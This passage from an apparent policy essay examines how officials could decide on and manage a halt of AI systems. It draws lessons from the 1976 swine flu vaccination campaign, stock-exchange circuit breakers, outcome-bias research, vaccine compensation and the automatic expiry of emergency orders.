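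Omission bias did not deter anyone from acting in this case. Ford was running for election, the vaccine seemed protective, and nobody yet knew of the side effect, so a pandemic without a vaccine seemed the worst political outcome. Decision-makers are less likely to be as eager to halt AI, because the harms of a halt would be large and obvious from the start.

The absence of a pandemic does not show that the decision to vaccinate was wrong. About 30 people with Guillain-Barré syndrome died after the injection. If the vaccine would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, a 0.3% chance of a pandemic would have been enough to justify those deaths. The stronger criticism is that officials decided too much at once. They could have made the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and begun injections only if the virus spread. Neustadt and Fineberg faulted them for committing early and not planning when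 to reconsider. Waiting would also have been risky, because flu can spread faster than a country can vaccinate its people. But the spring and summer passed without another outbreak, and officials had set no point at which they would review that evidence and decide whether to stop.

The false alarm also made the next decision harder. Joseph Califano became health secretary in January 1977. He recalls in an introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's report that less than two weeks later he had to decide whether to release flu vaccine that the government had withheld because of the paralysis cases. By then, public health authorities had lost much of their credibility.

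### Remedies from other fields

A trigger fixed in advance would let an official point to a rule when critics ask who was responsible for a halt. Stock exchanges already use such triggers. American circuit breakers stopped all share trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time without a serious dispute over whether to stop. China's new circuit breaker closed the market on two of its first four days in January 2016, apparently because traders rushed to sell before it could trigger, and regulators abandoned it. A trigger for AI would also have to produce few enough false alarms for governments to keep it. Officials watching AI do not have an undisputed number to act on, as exchanges do with share prices.

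Governments could also promise to judge officials on the evidence they had at the time, though people have a strong habit of judging decisions by their results. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a 1988 experiment, this time with 692 participants, and again found that people rated the same decision more highly when it had turned out well. The tennis study suggests a way to reduce this bias. Spranca and colleagues showed 57 students both endings side by side, and only eight judged the player's conduct worse when his plan succeeded than when it failed. An inquiry into a halt could ask its members to grade the decision twice, once as if a catastrophe had been coming and once as if it had not, or to grade it before they learned the result. Nobody appears to have tested either method on a real inquiry. Both would require officials to write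 down their estimates and reasons when they order the halt.

Compensation has a longer record. In 1976, insurers refused to cover the makers of the swine flu vaccine, and production was in doubt until Congress let injured people claim against the federal government instead. The government eventually paid about $90 million. Before such protection existed, Baron and Ritov point out, American law held companies liable for harm from a well-made compulsory vaccine but not for harm from failing to make one. Compensation kept the manufacturers involved, though it did nothing for Sencer. After an AI halt, a government could compensate hospitals and small firms, but it could hardly cover a worldwide loss of more than $5 trillion. Firms that expected full compensation would also have less reason to keep manual backups.

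Automatic expiry has a mixed record. Under a law passed in 1976, an American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. More than four decades later, presidents were still renewing the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Expiry requires someone to decide again, but it does little to end a measure when renewal is routine.

An expiry date also means that the systems restart unless officials act, which is dangerous if officials are reluctant to act. In the worked example, suppose officials suspend the systems under an order that lapses after a month unless they extend it. If they act on only half of the warnings, the expected loss is 8.25 units. If the systems instead stay off for the full 90 days unless officials order a restart, and officials act on only half of the clear results, the expected loss is 5.91 units. Hesitation does much less damage in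 the second arrangement because keeping safe systems off for the extra two months loses 3.33 units, while restarting dangerous ones adds about 800 units to the average loss. An order could keep the systems off until they pass the test and still expire on the 90th day.
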